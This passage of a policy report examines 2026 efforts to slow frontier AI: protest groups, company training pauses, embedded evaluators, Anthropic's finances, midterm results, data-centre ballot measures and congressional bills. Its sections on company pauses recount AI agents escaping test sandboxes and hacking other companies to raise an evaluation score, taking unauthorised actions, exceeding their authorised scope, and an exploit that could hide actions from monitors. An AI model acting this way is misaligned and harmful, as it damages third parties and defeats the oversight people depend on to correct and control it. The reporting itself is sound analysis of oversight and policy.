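The two camps have opposed each other in elections. In a North Carolina primary, a political committee led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed AI safety bill, faced Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. These contests make it harder for each side to trust the other, but they don't prove that the alliance is impossible, because candidates differ on many subjects besides AI.

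Waging Nonviolence (2025) compares AI campaigners to climate activists, who want clean energy rather than no energy. It urges the campaigners to join the two causes by connecting wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms with insiders' warnings about human survival. Wrongful arrests may persuade people that companies release systems they don't understand, but it is less obvious why they would persuade people that companies should stop training larger ones.

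### Pacing or a ban?

Supporters of a ban often quote people who oppose one. Irreplaceable's walkout page includes Amodei's line "We must slow the pace", but Amodei considers a general halt undesirable. His warning helps the campaign argue that AI is dangerous, though he might well testify against its bill.

A pacing law could help campaigners for a halt by creating the inspectors and legal powers that a later pause would need, but it could also hurt their cause by persuading voters and Congress that the problem had been dealt with. That risk is serious because likely voters clearly preferred guardrails to a ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll. A halt campaign that rejects every smaller measure may therefore lose most of its audience, but accepting such measures may cost it the urgency that brought its activists together.

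This division stems from a disagreement about the AI companies. De Simone complains that some safety advocates still sort the companies into good and bad, even though all the companies are in the same race. Other advocates have spent years working at these companies and believe they have made the companies safer. In a survey of safety experts, Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to the oil industry. If people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong".

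### Should the leading company set the pace?

Five days after Amodei's September essay, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was the wrong person to decide how fast AI should develop. Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere and agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

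Karpf accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He argues that Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already follows, which would give it an advantage over its competitors. He also expects the company to revise its proposals if they get in its way. He would rather have the government enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm they cause, as Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has urged.

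Karpf's most detailed objection concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An equally skilled evaluator earning a fifth as much would eventually apply for one of those jobs, and might hesitate to write a damaging report about a future employer. If Anthropic's funders paid evaluators equally well, the evaluators would depend on the people they were meant to check. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

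Anthropic had faced a similar charge in October 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Amodei replied that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers.

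Karpf claimed in September that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's November essay answers more of Karpf's case. In it, Amodei asks for a binding law that would let regulators block Anthropic's own models, an unlikely request from someone who wants self-regulation.

The exemption for small companies is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but Anthropic's main competitors are also large. If every frontier company has to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, the company in front is likely to stay there. The wait would still slow everyone down, as intended, so a rule can both favour Anthropic and reduce the danger. The problem of the evaluators' pay also remains, because a legal duty to admit them doesn't make them independent. Fees from national banks fund one of the main US bank regulators, and AI companies could similarly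 pay a public agency that hired the evaluators itself, though the evaluators might still hope for better-paid jobs at Anthropic.

### Do militant groups help or harm the cause?

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, expelled Stop AI's two founders because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. The pair set up Stop AI in 2024, and police later arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. One founder, Guido Reichstadter, also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that he took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days and drew wide press coverage but no response from the company.

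In November 2025, Stop AI's other founder allegedly assaulted a fellow leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that he had threatened to murder people there. Stop AI has since said that it removed both founders and remains committed to nonviolence.

On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and left after hearing that it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

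Social scientists call the most militant part of a movement its radical flank. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published experiments with about 2,800 people who read about animal rights or climate campaigns. Participants supported a moderate group more when its movement also had a faction that used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. In a later British study, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil after it blocked a motorway around London in 2022 also grew more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation.

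Violence by a movement can do lasting harm to its cause. Omar Wasow found in 2020 that white Americans who lived near nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s became more likely to vote Democratic, while those near violent protests moved towards the Republicans. He concluded that the Democrats probably lost the 1968 presidential election because of the violence.

Moderate AI groups benefit from comparison with more radical ones only if the public can tell them apart, and the names "PauseAI" and "Stop AI" are easy to confuse. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against treating people who want regulation or a pause as extremists, and thinks ignoring their concerns feeds resentment.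 Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, believes nonviolent protest gives angry people "something other than violence to do".

The attack did not visibly reduce concern about the speed of AI. Concern was no lower in YouGov's May poll than in Pew's February poll, though neither asked about the campaigners. The damage to PauseAI is clearer. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When her plane landed, reporters wanted to know about the man who had attacked Altman's house.

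## Have AI companies kept to their own pauses?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their most advanced work in 2026, and as far as outsiders can tell, they did what they announced. Most of the pauses lasted a few weeks or less and followed an incident in which the company's own agents had escaped its control. Nobody has tested whether a company would stop development for long, on its own, before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic once promised something close to that but withdrew the promise in February.

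### Why it is hard to slow down alone

A company that slows down alone gives up revenue, staff time and market position, while its rivals share the benefit of a safer industry. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, two companies, A and B, split a market worth 10, and each earns 5 if they move at the same speed. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Each company that races also adds to the risk of a disaster, which reduces A's and B's expected earnings by 2 each.

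| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Company A gets 1 more by racing whatever company B does, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both slowed down. Each company prefers to race because it gains 3 in the market and loses only 2 from the added danger to itself. If that danger rose above 3, each would do better to slow down regardless of its rival. Harm to everyone else doesn't affect a company's choice unless courts or regulators make the company pay for it.

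By this reasoning, a company is most likely to pause when its own risk has just increased, for example after its AI agents have attacked someone who might sue.

Real companies also compete on more than speed. Amodei argues in his November essay that responsible practices spread because they attract talent. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. If the effect is strong, slowing down hurts a company less than the table suggests. But the effect is probably strongest for practices that rivals can easily copy, unlike a long pause.

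### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its own set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. The first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In it, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without that commitment.

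Anthropic's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. By 2026, its models had become far more capable, so it was more likely to have to act on the pledge.

Company pledges may also serve a purpose even if companies don't keep them to the letter. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person essay on the policy, describes the hope that if many developers adopted a safeguard, regulators would find it easier to require, and voluntary practice would become the legal minimum. By that measure, Anthropic's withdrawal still did some damage, because a legislator who wants to require pauses can no longer point to a leading company that has promised one.

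### OpenAI's two weeks in August

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the internet. They had then hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) counts five victims, made up of Hugging Face and four services that OpenAI did not name.

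OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that, immediately after the incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs continued.

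Another reason, besides the attack, was OpenAI's early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy.

OpenAI restarted work in stages, as each part met new security requirements. Automated monitors now check what models do during training that involves tools, and OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra the following week.

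OpenAI has since cited the August pause as proof that it honours a commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The pause did fit that commitment, but OpenAI learned that its safeguards were inadequate only after its agents had broken into other companies. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are sufficient.

### Anthropic's riskier training environments

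In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

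By 31 August most of this training had resumed with a new classifier, a program that watches for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company modified the classifier so that training would not teach the model to evade it. Some high-risk environments remained closed until staff could review them by hand. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* notes that Anthropic gave no date for restarting the outside evaluations. That pause had a safety drawback, since fewer outsiders were testing the models while it lasted.

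### Eleven days in September

About a month after OpenAI announced its new defences, one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. This pause was wider than the one in August because it also covered internal use of frontier models. It ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart about three weeks later, on 23 October.

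During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training into offline environments and using the company's strongest models to test the boundaries of those environments.

The pause was useful, since OpenAI found and repaired weaknesses it hadn't known about. It is harder to judge whether 11 days was enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according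 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A cancelled release costs a company sales but needn't slow development. That autumn, Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to version 6.2 in the post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

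### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's latest pause is different because no incident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need. If the work isn't good enough by January, Anthropic will wait longer.

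According to Mynavi News, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running trained models), and was moving more than 100 others. Its most sensitive models must now run on computing clusters that few people can access. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

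Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to make later models more capable. Safety and security research can go ahead during the wait. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research, so it controls how strict the rule is.

The delay is also limited, because Anthropic's smaller research projects continue and will recover some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is a good reason to believe in the delay, but not in its exact length.

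The same commentary cites an earlier and longer hold. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

| Pause in 2026 | What prompted it | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | Concern about the model's hacking ability | Release of Mythos | About four months |
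| OpenAI, summer | Attack on Hugging Face; early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Three incidents during cyber tests | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
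| Anthropic, from November | No incident | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks, still under way in early December |

The longest pause listed, the Mythos hold, was preventive, so companies do sometimes act before an accident. But it applied only to release. The current delay applies to development, so it is the better test of whether a company will slow down alone. It would need to last much longer to resemble the year or two that Amodei hopes the industry can gain.

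All of these pauses were also at the company's discretion. Anthropic has now paused for six weeks, though its policy no longer obliges it to. That is to its credit, but rivals can't plan around a discretionary pause, and the public can't hold Anthropic to it.

### What became of the embedded evaluators

After Amodei committed Anthropic in September to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced the first partnership in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is an odd choice as an independent critic of the industry.

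The arrangement with METR is more convincing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six team members have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can have some material removed, such as customer data and details of how its models work. A team with that access should be able to check when pre-training really starts.

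OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. OpenAI promised them "deep access", which may include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the evaluation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

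The terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can see only what OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but these details come from the announcements.

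Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives a more favourable account. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits it worked under, which Apollo considers essential. If OpenAI refuses to share something important, the report's readers should at least learn that it refused.

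Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. So far, Anthropic has largely kept its word on evaluators, at least with METR, and OpenAI has partly kept its own. OpenAI might not have promised anything without Anthropic's move, which supports Amodei's claim that companies copy each other's good practices. But OpenAI adopted a weaker version, which suggests that a practice can lose much of its strength when another company copies it.

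### Revenue, investors and data centres

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News called the largest share offering in history. Its revenue had grown 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion in the third quarter. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company told investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue growth.

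Mowshowitz read the whole prospectus and concluded that Anthropic would not pace its development alone. He thought it would accept embedded evaluators, but would expect the rest of the industry to join any further measures. He also found that Anthropic's core business plan was to automate AI research, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. The delay and the 14-day wait go somewhat further than he expected, but neither requires Anthropic to abandon that plan.

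Neither company has published the financial cost of its pauses. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. Anthropic assigned around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from early April. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

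If Anthropic's sales kept growing by 45% a quarter and the delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, its revenue on any later date would be roughly 16% lower than without the delay. For a quarter the size of the last one, that is more than $2.5 billion. The real loss should be smaller, because Anthropic can still sell its existing models and release others. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

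Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors were unworried by the delay. OpenAI's experience is a little more informative. It paused training twice in the third quarter, yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was the company that struggled in those months, partly because Astra was so good. The pauses, each of two weeks or less, did not visibly weaken OpenAI's position, although any effect on later models would take longer to appear.

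A pause of a year or more would be harder to afford because of what the companies have promised to spend. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. Spread evenly, that is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, which would leave little for staff and other expenses. Some counts of its total infrastructure commitments are about twice as high.

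Anthropic warned that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share offering. Shareholders can't order it to speed up, because its founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The founders could therefore choose a long pause and fund it for a while, but Anthropic could lose customers to a faster rival, and it would still owe its cloud bills.

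## Has public concern changed what governments do?

Public concern has considerably changed local policy on data centres but has hardly affected national policy on frontier AI. In September 2026, Congress left to campaign for the midterms without acting, even though most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and the heads of several AI companies had asked for rules.

President Trump opposed restrictions. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already had great power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the US lose its edge over China. A week later, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins",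 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

At the end of the month, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Associated Press reports that it consists mostly of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and leaves room for later regulation. Auditors might find a reason to hold a model back, but companies do not have to act on their findings. The accord is close to the first of Amodei's three steps, outside evaluation, but omits the limits on speed that he wanted to follow it.

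### Why Congress did not act

A bill on AI has to get through a committee, the House and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and then the president has to sign it. Political scientists call these stages veto points because opponents can stop the bill at any one of them. A policy can therefore be popular at every stage and still be likely to fail. For example, if a bill had a 70% chance of passing each of five independent stages, its chance of becoming law would be 0.7^5, or about 17%.

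In September, AI bills in Congress were stalled at an early stage. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was writing one with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed any weak federal standard that would override state laws. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent for a bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch", a way to shut their AI systems down. A single objection defeats such a request. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them, as Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

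Voters gave AI little priority, which made it easy for Congress to delay. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published late that month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. The Senate's first move after the elections also concerned electricity. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits that includes protections for electricity customers, according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters see their electricity costs in a monthly bill but have no comparable reminder of the risk from frontier AI.

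Distrust of both parties probably weakened the incentive further. Neither had a clear lead on AI in the polls, so neither could count on winning votes by acting. Still, ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders in September to speed up the pending bills.

### Did money decide it?

AI interests spent heavily on the elections, but they did not all support the same side. Leading the Future backed pro-AI candidates, while Brad Carson's committee backed candidates who favoured safety rules. Companies that give to both parties can expect access to officials whoever wins, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that prominent AI companies put millions of dollars into Ohio races to support both Republicans and Democrats.

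The largest individual sum came from Elon Musk. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that he spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, a record for one donor in a single election cycle. Not all of that should be counted as money against a slowdown, because Musk supports Republicans for many reasons and had endorsed Amodei's September essay.

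Local campaigners won nearly all the ballot measures on data centres that followed. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group on their side, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in exaggerating the ratio, but even a much smaller one would show that spending has limits. Lobbying may work better in Congress, where a company only needs to persuade a few people at one veto point and most voters aren't watching.

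### The November midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This is probably the NBC exit poll in which, according to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters gave the subject heavy weight.

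56% is a high figure for an issue that had barely featured in earlier elections, but it is easy to read too much into it. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't distinguish people who fear superintelligence from people who object to a substation near their home. People can also name many issues as major factors, and the answer doesn't show which policy they wanted. An electrician hoping for work on a data centre could have given the same answer as a neighbour trying to stop it.

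Individual races are a little more informative. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after calling for an immediate moratorium on data centres. As reported, neither campaign centred on frontier AI.

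Two winners in Michigan went further. William Lawrence, elected to the House, built his campaign on opposition to a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate, wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Their victories show that candidates can hold these positions and win in a competitive state, at least in a very good year for Democrats. Finding out whether the positions won them votes would require comparing them with similar candidates who did not take those positions.

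### How many data-centre measures passed?

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra reviews for some industrial projects. These figures come from National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published after officials had counted the votes on all 41 measures but before they certified the results.

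Other totals differ mainly because they cover different periods. Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026* that Ballotpedia, an election encyclopedia, counted at least 50 measures for the whole of 2026, and that voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November, favouring limits in 46. Fox 2 Detroit gives 44 successful measures for November alone. That figure may come from adding the 40 to the four measures that Ballotpedia (2026) had counted as decided by August, all for limits.

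Tallies of ballot measures also depend on what they include. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker from the polling firm Redbud Consulting, includes non-binding advisory questions and counts a "no" to a proposed data centre as a vote to restrict. This is sensible, but it means that the number of wins for limits is higher than the number of new laws.

Only some of the 40 data centre measures were outright bans, although The New Republic's headline said all ten states "voted to ban them". In Ohio, which held 21 of the votes, Piqua, Urbana and three other communities approved outright bans, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Elsewhere, voters asked for public hearings or short moratoriums. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres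 that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that data center limits won 79% of the vote in Sunbury, 80% in Trenton and 87% in Perry.

### Is a vote against a data centre a vote to slow AI?

Judging by the reasons voters give for opposing data centres, public concern about AI has mostly not changed what governments do. In Ohio, people told WVXU about electricity bills they could barely afford, as well as noise, pollution, water use and secretive local officials. In Fox Business, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists similar concerns about energy bills, land use and local control. A data centre used only for films and online shopping could prompt all of these complaints.

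The design of the measures also suggests local concerns rather than a view on AI, because a local limit satisfies someone who wants quiet even if the developer builds in the next county. The common 25-megawatt limit does exclude the giant data centres that AI companies want while sparing conventional ones. But National Law Review attributes this to worries about the electricity grid and household bills, so it is weak evidence of a view on AI.

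Two Ohio polls from October suggest that opposition to data centres isn't purely local. Ohio Northern University found that 55% of adults opposed data centres in their own communities, while Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. If people objected only to having a data centre nearby, support for the wider ban should have been lower than opposition to local data centres. But the polls asked different questions, a temporary ban is easier to accept, and a new data centre anywhere in Ohio may raise electricity prices across the state.

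Some politicians want to connect opposition to data centres with support for AI regulation. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The moratorium would therefore serve as leverage for regulation, an option that voters in Ohio were not offered.

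The votes may still slow AI a little by making new sites harder to find. They will have less effect than one might expect from the margins, because Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead. Existing data centres may become more valuable, since they will face less new competition. Supporters of a slowdown can learn more from how local groups organised. These groups turned a complaint into binding rules within months, against much richer opponents, because they had a specific target and an official who had to act on the result.

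### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which contains both a pause and a prohibition, is the bill closest to what campaigners want. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 a day later.

The pause would cover advanced AI, which the House bill generally defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one that had not already been released.

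This is broader than a stop to new models because it also covers fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. A hospital could keep using a large model but could not retrain it for its own patients. Read literally, the rule could also stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous fault. Casar has expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs and correctly stresses that the bill would not pause all AI, since smaller systems could continue.

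When the pause ended, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and would need the department's approval before deploying it publicly.

The prohibition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would have no end date. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. "Match" is a much lower bar than "significantly outperform", the wording in the Future of Life Institute's statement.

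The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring also lists the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents gained such access at Hugging Face in July, so the ban could cover systems that companies already have, depending on how the department and the courts read these terms.

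Under the bill, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face court-ordered dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

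How the pause ends may matter as much as its scope. If a president left posts in the department empty, the pause would continue, so inaction would favour people who want to stop AI. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules. The bill leaves much to the head of the department, and until January 2029 President Trump would make that appointment.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

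### The FRONTIER Act and other bipartisan bills

Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, development would continue unless the government stepped in. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill, which had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and give independent auditors access.

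One clause would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". Amodei has asked for such a power to cover all three. But waiting until a risk is imminent may be too late if it builds up over several generations of models, and the secretary would answer to a president who rejects restrictions.

The main dispute is over state laws. The original bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it support among Democrats and safety advocates. Trahan has been reworking it to override only weaker state laws and to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trahan may go ahead without him, which would please her party but could lose her Republican votes in the Senate.

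Two other bipartisan proposals are narrower. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Kennedy's version would leave the decision to shut down with companies.

*S. 2938* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that deployed an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to the copy of the text on congress.wiki. The bill would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute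 (MIRI) welcomes the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, although it wants a worldwide halt. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* argues that the government would learn what is happening from the tests, which would inform later action.

### What could pass under divided government?

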